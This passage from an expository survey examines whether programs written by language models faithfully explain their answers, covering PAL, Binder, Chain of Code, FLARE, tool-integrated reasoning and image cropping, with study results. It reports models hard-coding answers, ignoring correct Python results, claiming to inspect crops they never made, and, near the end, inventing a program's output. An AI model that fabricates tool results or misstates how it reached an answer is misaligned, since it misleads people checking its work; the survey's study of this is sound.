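Three of the classes count as grounded in a mathematical concept: programs that call a library function, such as one for the greatest common divisor, programs that define that function from scratch, and programs that use only basic operations because the problem needs nothing more. The ungrounded classes are brute-force searches, incoherent programs, and programs with "no logic", which return a result without calculating it.

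Two of the researchers labelled 300 programs by hand and used 210 of them to train a simple classifier on features of the code, such as the number of function calls and loops. On the rest, the classifier agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, compared with 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini, so they used it for the full set. The table gives its results for ASDiv, with the accuracy of the answers for three of the classes.

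| Model | Ungrounded programs | Accuracy with library calls | Accuracy with brute force | Accuracy with no logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 14% | 90.5% | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 26% | 86% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open) | 7% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| StarCoder2 15B (open) | 29% | 48% | 47.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 43% | 35.7% | 53.7% | 57.5% |

Grounding seems to work better for stronger models than for weaker ones. Al-Khalili and colleagues conclude instead that it works better for closed models than for open ones, but Qwen2.5 is open and had both the fewest ungrounded programs and the highest accuracy with library calls, though its two scores of 100% come from very few programs. The researchers also read 20 library-based programs by StarCoder2 and Llama, and 18 of the programs called the wrong concept.

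The "no logic" class, which made up 16% of StarCoder2's programs, gives a direct but rough count of hard-coded answers. One example in the labelling instructions is `x = 6 # lcm of 3 and 2`, where Python stores the 6 without computing the least common multiple mentioned in the comment. Another example asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, one of them twice the other. The program starts with `x = 4` and `y = 8`, so the model has already solved the equations, and Python only computes the divisor with a library function.

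On MATH500, a harder set that includes competition problems, the share of programs with library calls halved and the share of brute-force and "no logic" programs doubled. StarCoder2's "no logic" programs were right 46.1% of the time, but its programs with library calls were right only 10% of the time. Al-Khalili and colleagues suspect the model had memorised answers. Another possibility is that a model writes a bare answer mainly when the problem is easy enough to do without code. The "no logic" class also includes programs that work out the answer in comments, as many of GPT-4o-mini's did.

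The brute-force figures overstate how many programs are right for a bad reason. Suppose a problem asks for two whole numbers that add up to 12 and meet another condition. If a program tries every pair and only 4 and 8 work, it has proved that there is no other solution. The classifier doesn't distinguish a complete search like this from an incomplete one.

For some problems, search is the right method. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on combinatorial problems with and without Python. Access to Python raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's from 18.5% to 70.5%. Models that could turn the constraints into a search gained the most.

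### When a search stands in for a proof

Many competition problems need an argument that a search can't supply. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, describe a fault they call Tool-Induced Myopia, in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. The definition assumes that the model calls the tool correctly and the code runs without errors. Using Python for an exact calculation is fine if the model also gives the necessary derivation. The models in this study read the results and wrote the final solution themselves, so the guarantee claimed for Faithful CoT doesn't cover them. However, a Faithful CoT program could contain the same searches.

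One of their examples comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is to find every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Working by hand, the model checked only the case where the two largest numbers form the third pair, and found the set from 6 to 11 (6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11). It then ran a script that tried every pairing for each starting number up to some limit. The script found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7, and the model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

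They are the only solutions, but proving this requires a short argument that the model never gave. If n is the smallest number, the two products on one side add up to more than 2n², while the product on the other side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). From n = 11 onwards, the sum is too big, so only the starting numbers from 1 to 10 need to be checked.

In another example, o4-mini had to find how many squares of a 7 × 7 board a chess piece can visit without repeating one, if every move takes it to a neighbouring column. The model correctly answered 43. It suggested that a computer search would find such a route, and asserted that no route was longer. Finding a route would prove that 43 squares are possible, but failing to find a longer one proves nothing unless the search is complete. The upper limit is easy to prove here too. The piece alternates between odd and even columns, and the even columns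 have only 21 squares, so it can visit at most 22 squares in the odd ones, or 43 in total.

To measure the fault, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's selections in it. The team then tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without Python. For problems with correct answers, GPT-5 counted how many steps of a reference solution the model had left out, and chose which of the model's two solutions, with or without Python, was better reasoned.

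| Model | Correct answers, without → with Python | Reference steps missing, without → with | Solution without Python preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 41.3% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 52.4% |

On average, Python improved the answers and slightly worsened the reasoning. The effect on reasoning was uneven, and GPT-5 preferred the solutions Claude Opus 4 wrote with Python to those it wrote without. Missing steps are also an imperfect measure of reasoning, since a valid solution can take a different route from the reference. Even without Python, the models left out nearly half the reference steps, and *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) also presents olympiad problems that models answered correctly through flawed reasoning.

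With Python, algebra and arithmetic mistakes became rarer, but logical leaps and unsupported assumptions became more common in nearly all the models. The gap in reasoning also widened as models ran code more often, but running code may not be the cause, since harder problems probably prompt more runs.

Two of the study's researchers read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found Tool-Induced Myopia in 54.3% of them. All of these solutions had correct answers, but GPT-5 had rated the version without Python as better, a separate scoring model had flagged errors in the steps, and many reference steps were missing. The result shows that the automatic measures pick out real cases, but because the solutions were chosen for looking suspicious, it doesn't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary ones.

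Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a prompt instruction to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions better than the ordinary ones with Python 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was further training on pairs of solutions with the same results, where one solution gave a derivation and the other relied on the code's output. Accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%, and GPT-5 rated the new solutions better 58.2% of the time. However, the scoring model rated individual steps lower after either remedy.

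### Whether a checker can use the record

Someone who believes in faithfulness by construction can accept all these results, since Lyu and colleagues never promised valid reasoning. On this view, a checker needs a faithful record of bad reasoning. If the program about n³ − n came with an elegant proof that had played no part in the answer, readers would trust the program more, even though they would know less about where the answer came from.

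Some definitions of faithfulness rule out this defence. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls reasoning faithful only if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. The Karachi chain would fail that test even though the solver ran its code. But separate verdicts on what the system did and whether it was reasonable would be more useful to a checker than this single one, since a person has to know what the system did before judging it.

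The defence works when the bad reason appears in the code and the checker can recognise it. Anyone who knows Python can see `range(1, 31)` and ask about 31. The defence works less well for the Karachi chain, because the checker has to read the comments and know some geography, and a correct answer gives them little reason to look. For `x = 6`, the record is accurate but contains no reasoning to check, so the checker has to solve the problem again.

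Experiments with readers give the defence some support. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for errors planted in solutions to school maths problems. They found 73.5% of the errors in an ordinary chain of thought and 82.5% in a code-like version that they could step through line by line. Ordinary text with similar controls and coloured highlights reached 80.6%, so those features probably account for much of the benefit. The code also only displayed the solution, and a planted slip in school arithmetic is easier to spot than a missing proof.

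People are not good judges of which format helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 people on six formats, none of them programs. The participants preferred formats with explicit plans or subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in a simple chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they also marked correct reasoning as wrong more often, the same mistake Lyu and colleagues' workers made with dates.

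The defence depends mainly on the bad reason staying visible. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that weaker models' answers often contained phrases that revealed a shortcut, such as "one numerically finds", while stronger models such as GPT-5 replaced a derivation with code results without any such sign. Training a model to write derivations could make the shortcut harder to see if the model still gets its answer from a search and adds the derivation afterwards. In a system like PAL, the search that produced the answer at least remains in the code, even if the comments are misleading.

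## Programs that the language model itself runs in part

One of PAL's answers can be traced entirely through the code because Python runs every line. This meets step 2 of the argument for faithfulness by construction, which requires that deterministic software separate from the model ran the program. Some systems relax this condition because many questions need judgements that no code can make. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting how often someone is sarcastic. Python can count, but a function that recognises sarcasm would need more special cases than anyone could write down.

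In PAL and Faithful CoT, the model has to make such judgements while it writes the program, and Python receives only the results, as with the list of vegetables. Alternatively, the program can contain a gap that a model fills while the program runs.

### Queries that call the model

*Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents Binder, a system that answers questions about tables mostly using SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In one example, the question is which shirt from North America with no chemicals sold best. The table gives each shirt's country but not its continent, so SQL alone can't find the answer.

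A Binder program can contain a call such as `f("North America?"; Made_in)` in place of a column name. When the program runs, the system sends the question and the column of countries to the model, which returns a new column of yes or no answers. A second call checks the shirts' descriptions for chemicals. The SQL interpreter can then filter and sort these columns like any others. Codex both wrote the programs and answered the calls.

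On a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, Binder scored 64.6%, compared with 61.1% for plain SQL and 48.7% for Codex answering directly from the table. About a fifth of the questions can't be written in SQL. On those, Binder scored 41.3%, plain SQL 31.2%, and Codex answering directly 40.3%. So on the questions that most needed calls to the model, Binder's program was only slightly more accurate than a direct answer, and its main benefit was the record it left.

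That record was often better than plain SQL's. On 100 of these questions that both methods had answered correctly, Cheng and colleagues found that 33% of the SQL programs were spurious, compared with 12% of the Binder programs. A program that can't check which continent a country is in must use a substitute, such as searching for "Canada", which works only if the right shirt happens to be Canadian. A program with a model call in it can therefore be a better explanation than one run entirely by an interpreter.

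The calls also mean that a correct program can give a wrong answer, which doesn't happen in PAL. Of 100 wrong answers that Cheng and colleagues examined, 15 came from correct programs whose execution went wrong.

Binder does not limit how much a call to the model can cover. Cheng and colleagues note that a program may pass the whole question and table to a single call, which is the same as having the model answer directly. Such a program is like `answer = 8`, except that the model works out the answer during execution instead of setup.

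### Lines that Python cannot run

In Chain of Code, the model writes a program that may call undefined functions, and Python tries to run it one line at a time. If a line fails, the system gives the model the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables. The model then predicts the variables' values after that line, and Python continues from there. Li and colleagues call the model in this role an "LMulator".

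One of their examples asks how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The program goes through the list and calls `is_fruit` on each item. Python has no such function, so the model supplies each verdict and Python adds up the numbers. The answer is 7, so the model didn't count the pepper as a fruit. A botanist would count it and get 8. A reader can see that the model considered the pepper and rejected it, but not why, whereas a PAL program would leave the pepper off the list.

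With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Chain of Code scored 84% on 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 72% for chain of thought. When Li and colleagues counted every program that Python couldn't finish as a failure, the score was 48%, so Chain of Code's advantage on these tasks depended on the model running the code that Python couldn't.

The division of work between the model and Python is less clear than the fruit example suggests. Another example contains the line `answer += is_sarcastic('you don't say')`, which should add 1 if the remark is sarcastic. Python can't run the line, so the model predicts that `answer` goes from 0 to 1, doing the addition as well as judging the sarcasm. The model also takes over after any error, so a misspelt variable name could leave it doing arithmetic that Python would have done correctly.

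### Where the explanation ends

A made-up program shows which parts a reader can explain. Olivia has sent three messages about the bagel shop: "Great, another stale bagel", "The shop opens at eight" and "I just love queueing for an hour". The question is how many of them are sarcastic.

```
count = 0
for text in messages:
    verdict = is_sarcastic(text)
    if verdict:
        count = count + 1
answer = count
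```

| Step | Done by | Result | Does the program explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the count | Python | 0 | Yes |
| Judge the first message | Model | True | No |
| Add 1 | Python | 1 | Yes |
| Judge the second message | Model | False | No |
| Skip the addition | Python | 1 | Yes |
| Judge the third message | Model | True | No |
| Add 1 | Python | 2 | Yes |
| Copy the count to the answer | Python | 2 | Yes |

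The program explains how the answer was computed, except for what happens inside each call to `is_sarcastic`. A reader can learn that the answer is 2 because the model judged the first and third messages sarcastic and Python counted them. But the program doesn't show why the model judged the first message sarcastic, because it gives only the function's name for that step.

The earlier formula for the probability of an answer needs another term, because the same program can now return different values. If r stands for the list of replies that the model gives during the run, the formula becomes:

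P(a | Q) = Σ_C P(C | Q) × Σ_r P(r | C, Q) × [run(C, r) = a]

Suppose the model would reply True to the three messages with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, independently of each other. The answer is then 2 with probability 0.674. The correct verdicts (True, False, True) account for 0.648 of this, and the remaining 0.026 comes from runs with two wrong verdicts that cancel out.

Binder and Chain of Code differ most in the middle term, P(r | C, Q). A call in Binder contains only a short question and some data, so this term doesn't depend on Q unless the program passes the whole question along. The question still affects the answer only through the program, but the model now affects the answer both by writing the program and by answering the calls. In Chain of Code, the term depends on Q because the model receives the question each time it takes over running the program.

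Suppose the question included the remark "I think the answer is 3". The remark could not influence a Binder call that contained only the second message. In Chain of Code, the model would see the remark while judging that message and might reply True to reach 3. The question can therefore influence the answer directly, as it can in an ordinary chain of thought. Li and colleagues tested accuracy and robustness to different prompts, but they did not test for this influence, so how often it occurs is unknown.

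### Steps that do not match their names

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020), which predates these systems, shows how a function's name can mislead. It examines programs made of small trained networks called modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs in a picture, filters out those that aren't black, and checks whether the two counts are equal. In one case the program correctly answered "false", but the module for finding dogs had missed one and had merged the finding and filtering into a single step.

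The training had rewarded only correct final answers, so nothing forced each module to do its own job. Subramanian and colleagues proposed testing "module-wise faithfulness" by comparing each module's output with what a person would expect from its name. They collected human labels for 536 examples with pictures and 215 with text. Modules trained only on final answers were not faithful by this measure, even when the researchers supplied correct programs. Training some modules on their own tasks helped. Restricting modules' inputs also helped, because a counting module with access to the picture, for example, could learn to find the objects itself.

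Binder and Chain of Code use one general model that was not trained jointly with the program, so it should be less likely to merge steps. Subramanian and colleagues' result is still relevant to the choice between them, because it supports giving each step as little information as possible. It also suggests checking a call such as `is_sarcastic` by running it on sentences that people have labelled and measuring how often it agrees with them. This would give an error rate but would not guarantee that a call is correct.

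### FLARE's simulated search

*FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) answers questions without a solver. The model first writes a plan, then a program in Prolog, a language of facts and rules. Prolog would normally search for a combination of facts that satisfies the rules, going back to try another whenever one fails. In FLARE, the model writes out what that search would look like and then gives the answer. The program doesn't have to be valid Prolog, so the method can be applied to questions that are hard to formalise.

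The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with three methods.

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Faithful CoT | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.8 | 75.8 | 68.1 |
| Date questions | 69.9 | 73.5 | 82.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 51.7 | 51.5 | 65.5 |
| Sport | 95.8 | 52.3 | 85.6 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 4.3 | 12.1 | 49.8 |

Simulation cost accuracy on school maths, where Python is at its best, and beat Faithful CoT on the other four datasets.

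FLARE doesn't use a solver, so Arakelyan and colleagues couldn't claim it was faithful by construction and measured its faithfulness instead. They ran the model's programs in real Prolog afterwards, discarded those that produced an error, and compared each real search with the simulated one. They scored the similarity with ROUGE-Lsum, a measure from research on text summaries. It is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and ranges from 0 to 1.

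Answers with higher scores were more often correct. That might mean following the program leads to better answers, but easy questions could also produce the pattern, since their searches tend to be short and easy to simulate. The score also gives little information about which words differ. If a real search has 20 words and the simulated one matches it except for ending in "no" instead of "yes", the score is about 0.95.

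In tests of three models on three datasets, on average about 67% of the programs ran, and those that ran gave the right answer only 47% of the time. The faithfulness score therefore leaves out about a third of the programs, including those that could only be simulated.

Arakelyan and colleagues also looked for facts and rules that appeared in the simulated search but not in the program. They report rates from 49.3% for GPT-3.5 to 63.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models. These rates exclude results derived during the search, such as 11 from 5 + 6. However, the comparison required an exact text match, so a reworded fact counted as missing from the program. Even so, a reader would often be wrong to assume that the simulated search used only what was in the program.

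Another limit is that a simulation can match a program perfectly even when the program does not address the question. In the figure that introduces FLARE, the question is whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good. The program contains facts about medicinal, cosmetic and industrial uses and about an emulsifier, but none about taste. Its goal is to combine aloe vera with something derived from petroleum. The simulated search returns "yes", as real Prolog would. The mismatch between the question and the program may be a slip in the illustration.

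Arakelyan and colleagues point out that a perfect score would amount to running the program, as Faithful CoT does. They want a simulation that mostly follows the program but can also use common sense. This is a reasonable aim for accuracy, but it conflicts with using the program as an explanation, because the program can't explain an answer the model reached by departing from it.

### Changing what the operators mean

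Even when a simulation gives the right result, the model may not have followed the program's rules. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the rules in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2026). They gave 11 models programs in a small version of the language C, along with a formal definition of what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables.

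In one condition, familiar operators swapped meanings, so the plus sign meant subtraction and the minus sign addition, "less than" meant "greater than", and "and" meant "or". A model that followed these definitions would work out 5 + 3 as 2. In another condition, the operators kept their usual meanings but were written in letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which the models would rarely have seen.

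The table gives the percentage of final values that six of the models got right on short programs written by people. The rules were written in a notation called small-step semantics.

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
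| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most models did far worse with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols. They could often learn a new symbol from its definition but not override the usual meaning of a familiar one. Most had been nearly perfect at matching individual rules to descriptions, so difficulty with the notation doesn't explain this gap. The notation did matter for some models, though, and QwQ's score on swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71% when the rules were written in a second notation.

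Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, and newer models may well match or beat it. But on much longer, randomly generated programs, its score also fell, from 69% under the usual rules to 39% with swapped meanings. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 55% to 17%.

Success under the usual rules is weak evidence that a model followed them. GPT-5-mini predicted every final value correctly on the short programs both with and without the definitions, so its perfect score with them doesn't show that it used them.

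Thimmaiah and colleagues also had the models write out every step of a run, giving the rule applied and the values after it. The test is strict, since one wrong rule makes the whole sequence wrong. Under the usual rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole sequence right for only 32% of the short programs, GPT-5-mini for 17% and QwQ for none, although these models could nearly always predict a program's final state.

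When a language model simulates a program's execution, the names in the program can affect the result in a way they don't in Python. Suppose a program defines `is_cheap` as true for any price above $10. Python would return True for a $15 bagel, whatever the function is called. A model simulating the same line might go by the usual meaning of "cheap" and return False. If a function such as `is_sarcastic` is undefined, the model has only the name to define it.

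However, *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reviews studies in which models trained on records of real program runs learned to track the order in which lines run and the values of variables. The models trained for *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* still had trouble with operations such as multiplying large numbers, but the paper suggests that a full simulated run could one day explain why a program passes a test by accident. The model would also generate that explanation, so someone would have to check it against a real run.

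### What interpreters still guarantee

When an interpreter runs everything except the calls to the model, the program is still guaranteed to determine the order of the steps and how they combine, given the model's replies. If the system saves the replies, anyone can put them back into Olivia's program, change one from True to False, and see the count fall from 2 to 1. Without saved replies, the model may give different ones on a second run. In Chain of Code, this guarantee covers only the lines that Python ran, and in FLARE nothing enforces it.

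Commercial and research database systems now offer this arrangement. *iPDB* (2026) gives the example of a query that finds negative reviews of *Titanic*. Ordinary SQL selects the film, and a model decides whether each review is negative. *PROBE* (2026) defines the result of such a filter as exactly the rows that the model labels 1, without assuming that the labels are correct. A user can therefore be sure that the model labeled every review in the result as negative, but not that every review is negative. *Larch* (Zhao, 2026) states that database engines treat these model calls as black boxes.

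Making fewer model calls to save money can hide more of the work inside each call. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model writes Python that can send text to a model through a function called `llm_query`. Under one version of the instructions, the model should group items in fives, making 200 calls instead of 1,000. The program then shows which five items went into each call, but not how the model dealt with each one.

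A call to a model can also start another program. The instructions in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) include a function that passes a subproblem to another model, which writes and runs its own code. If the system saves that code, a reader can follow the explanation one level further, up to the next judgement that a model makes without code.

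## When the model reads the program's result and then writes its own answer

In Binder and Chain of Code, a language model helps to run the program, but the answer is still the value that the program returns, which is step 1 of the argument for faithfulness by construction. That step does not hold for systems that use tool-integrated reasoning. In these systems, the model writes text and code, Python runs the code, and the model reads the result, continues from there, and eventually writes the answer itself. Program of Thoughts and Faithful CoT already did this on a small scale for the multiple-choice questions in AQuA.

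### From text to code and back

With tool-integrated reasoning, Olivia's question might go like this:

| Step | Produced by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Model | Olivia buys five bagels at $3 each, so the cost has to come off her $23. |
| Code | Model | `print(23 - 5 * 3)` |
| Result | Python | 8 |
| More text | Model | $8 is less than $23, which makes sense. |
| Final answer | Model | 8 |

When the model finishes a block of code, the software around it pauses generation, runs the code and adds the output to the text. The model then continues predicting tokens from the question, its own reasoning, the code and the result. This cycle can repeat many times before the model answers.

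Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, describe the process as a record that grows by three items in each round: a piece of reasoning, a piece of code and the result of running it. The model writes the first two from the question and the record so far. Only the result comes from Python. If H stands for the finished record, the probability of an answer a to a question Q is

P(a | Q) = Σ_H P(H | Q) × P(a | Q, H)

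For PAL, the last term could only be 1 or 0. Here it is a probability that depends on the model and is again conditioned on the question, as in an ordinary chain of thought. Python's result is only one of several inputs. The code explains the 8 in the third row of the table, but the design doesn't guarantee that it also explains the 8 in the last row.

If a model always copied the last result into its answer, the last term would again be 1 or 0 and the earlier argument would apply. Researchers have to measure how close real models come to always copying the result.

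### How models learn to use Python

Developers often train this behaviour in two stages. In the first, the model imitates another model's complete records, including text, code and results. In the second, it attempts new problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that ended in a correct answer. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both stages on two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Their second stage rewarded only the final answer, so a correct answer that contradicted Python's result received the same reward as one that followed it.

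Before this training, the models hardly used Python. On BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, the larger model got 66% right without a tool and 58% with access to Python, even though it almost never used it. The smaller model's score fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, and it ran code about once every 14 attempts.

When such a model runs code, it may do so only after long reasoning in text. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the larger model had to count patterns, treating those that differ only by a symmetry as one. The standard method averages over the symmetries, and the average must be a whole number, but the model's reasoning gave 2,420 / 32 = 75.625. The model then wrote one program that used the same flawed assumptions as constants and rounded the result down to 75. It answered 75, but the correct answer is 88.

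The program's result and the final answer agree in this case, but the program explains very little because the model made its mistakes before it wrote any code, and rounding removed the only visible sign of them. After training, the same model ran code between stretches of reasoning and got 88.

How often a model runs code depends partly on which records it learned to imitate. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues compared two models as teachers. GPT-OSS-120B wrote short pieces of code, averaging 137 tokens, and used Python on nearly every problem. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer programs and used no Python on about a third of the problems. The 4-billion-parameter student model ran code 29.3 times per problem after learning from GPT-OSS-120B, and 1.2 times after learning from MiniMax-M2.7. With 29 runs, a reader can't treat any single program as the explanation and has to work out which results the model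 used.

Many of the questions don't need code. The fully trained larger model got 82.5% of the BeyondAIME problems right with Python and 71.0% without it, so it could probably have answered most of the ones it got right with Python in text alone. When the program's result matches the model's answer, the result may have produced that answer or only confirmed one the model had already worked out.

### When Python is right and the model is wrong

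Xu and colleagues open with a case where the program's result and the model's answer differ. The problem is to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and a point on the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model's code returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning.

The algebra is short enough to check. A point on the curve has a squared distance of x² + (x²/2 − 9)² from the origin. Writing u for x² turns this into u²/4 − 8u + 81, which is smallest when u = 16, and there it equals 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. The nearest points are (4, −1) and (−4, −1), and 16 + 1 is indeed 17. (The value 18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis, which are slightly further away.)

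To find out how common this is, Xu and colleagues had a language model examine more than 32,000 cases. For each case, they gave it the question, the correct answer, a reference solution and everything the tested model had written. It then judged whether the tested model's reasoning had conflicted with Python's result and, if so, which one the tested model had followed.

Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved such a conflict. In over half of the conflicts, the model kept its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues call a case "Tool Ignored" when, as in the one above, the code's result was correct but the model gave a different answer. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors in each of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets they tested.

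These numbers are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the code as an explanation. A reader who sees a correct program beside one of these wrong answers will look for the error in the program and won't find it.

One limit of the audit is that its verdicts come from a language model. Another is that these rates cover only wrong answers. They leave out any case where the model overrode Python's result and got the answer right, so we can't use them to work out how often overriding is a mistake. In the remaining conflicts, the model followed Python's result and was still wrong, so following the result doesn't guarantee a right answer. All the tested models are open ones with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may behave differently.

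Some of the models were also doing what their instructions allowed. The prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the systems tested, calls the result of running code "only auxiliary" and lets the model "believe or not believe it". The prompt for another system, DemyAgent, suggests using the tool to verify a result before answering, which makes Python a check on an answer the model already has.

### A remedy based on confidence

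Xu and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour without retraining. Their method rests on an observation: when a model's reasoning up to that point is incomplete or flawed, it tends to be less certain about the code it writes next. The software therefore measures that certainty before the model reads the result. For each token of the code, it takes the probability of the most probable token at that position, and it combines these values as a geometric mean:

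confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a piece of code has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90. Its confidence is the cube root of their product (0.882), or about 0.959, which is just below the 0.96 threshold used in the main tests.

If the confidence reaches the threshold, the software adds a sentence to the record saying that the model has great confidence in the code and should believe the result. Otherwise, it adds one saying that the model has no confidence in the code and should consider improving it or changing its reasoning.

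Across eight models, average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. For the four models with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points on the Minerva dataset, but by no more than 3 points on either MATH-500 or a set of olympiad problems. Some correct results still went unused, because the models didn't always follow the added sentence.

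The remedy brings answers closer to Python's results, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because the model still writes the answer. The confidence score measures how sure the model was of its code, not how much of the problem the code solves. For example, a model could be almost certain of every token in `answer = 8`, even though that line states the answer without computing it.

The added sentences also make the record harder to interpret. Software writes them in the first person, so a later reader would naturally mistake "I have great confidence in the code above" for the model's own words. The sentence does reflect the model's token probabilities, but the model never reported that confidence itself.

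### Cropping the wrong part of the picture

The same problem occurs when models use code to examine pictures. Some models that accept images can crop a large photograph to inspect a small object before answering a question about it. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a crop that looks like evidence for the answer actually is.

GPT-4o received each crop with the original question and judged whether the crop showed the relevant object or region. If a model made several crops, only one had to show it. On V*, a set of visual search questions, 57% of the correct answers from a model called DeepEyes came with a crop that showed the target, compared with 43% for another model, Pixel-Reasoner. The models gave their other correct answers without a crop of the right part of the picture.

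The next table adds two models, Thyme and the researchers' own CodeV, and a harder set of high-resolution pictures called HRBench-8K. Each figure is a percentage of all the questions in the set.

| Model | V*: correct | V*: correct, with the target in a crop | HRBench-8K: correct | HRBench-8K: correct, with the target in a crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
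| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

DeepEyes and CodeV were equally accurate on V*, but CodeV's crops showed the target far more often. On the harder pictures, even CodeV's crops showed the target for fewer than one in five of its correct answers.

Hou and colleagues blame the practice of rewarding these models for correct answers regardless of how they used their tools. When the researchers trained their own model with that reward alone, it drifted towards answering in text without cropping anything. CodeV's training added a second reward, based on another model's judgement of whether each crop contained useful evidence. That model saw the crop and the question, but not CodeV's reasoning or code. GPT-4o answered nearly the same question in the test, so CodeV had in effect been trained for the test, unlike the other models.

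A crop can also show the right object and still have no effect on the answer. Hou and colleagues tested this on V* by masking each crop, replacing it with random noise or a different part of the picture, or removing it before the models saw it. The final answer changed for 1.0% to 4.2% of questions with Pixel-Reasoner, 4.7% to 5.8% with DeepEyes, and 8.0% to 9.6% with CodeV.

CodeV's reasoning was much more sensitive, with its text changing for 79% to 90% of the questions, compared with 3% to 6% for DeepEyes. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops, which seems right for its reasoning. But its answer stayed the same more than 90% of the time without the crop. The model could still answer from the whole picture, so the crop seldom determined the answer.

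### Results of runs that never took place

Thyme's very low figures in the table have a different cause. Hou and colleagues read its records and found that it called an image tool in fewer than 10% of its attempts. It often reasoned in text as though it were looking at a cropped image, when it hadn't made one. Someone who reads such a record without the log of tool calls could easily believe that the model had examined a close-up.

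Cheng, Zhang and colleagues give a more elaborate case, in which a model invents a program's output. They had trained the model only on records containing code and results, then gave it a problem without access to Python. The problem concerns the smallest positive whole number that can't be written as a sum of exactly 7,263 powers of 2, where each power may be added or subtracted.

The model first wrote a program to find every number up to 31 that four powers can make. It then invented the program's output: the numbers from 0 to 30, followed by `False` for 31. It concluded that 31 can't be made and moved on to five powers, with a second program and another invented output. It derived a general rule from these results. Later it repeated nearly identical lines of code more than 1,500 times, until it ran out of space without giving an answer.

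The invented result is wrong. Because 31 = 16 + 16 − 2 + 1, a real run that completed would have returned `True`. The output also doesn't fit the program above it, which prints only the ten largest numbers it finds and leaves out 0. The invented list starts at 0 and includes far more than ten numbers. A careful reader could notice from this that the output was invented, but nobody could if the model had invented a better one.

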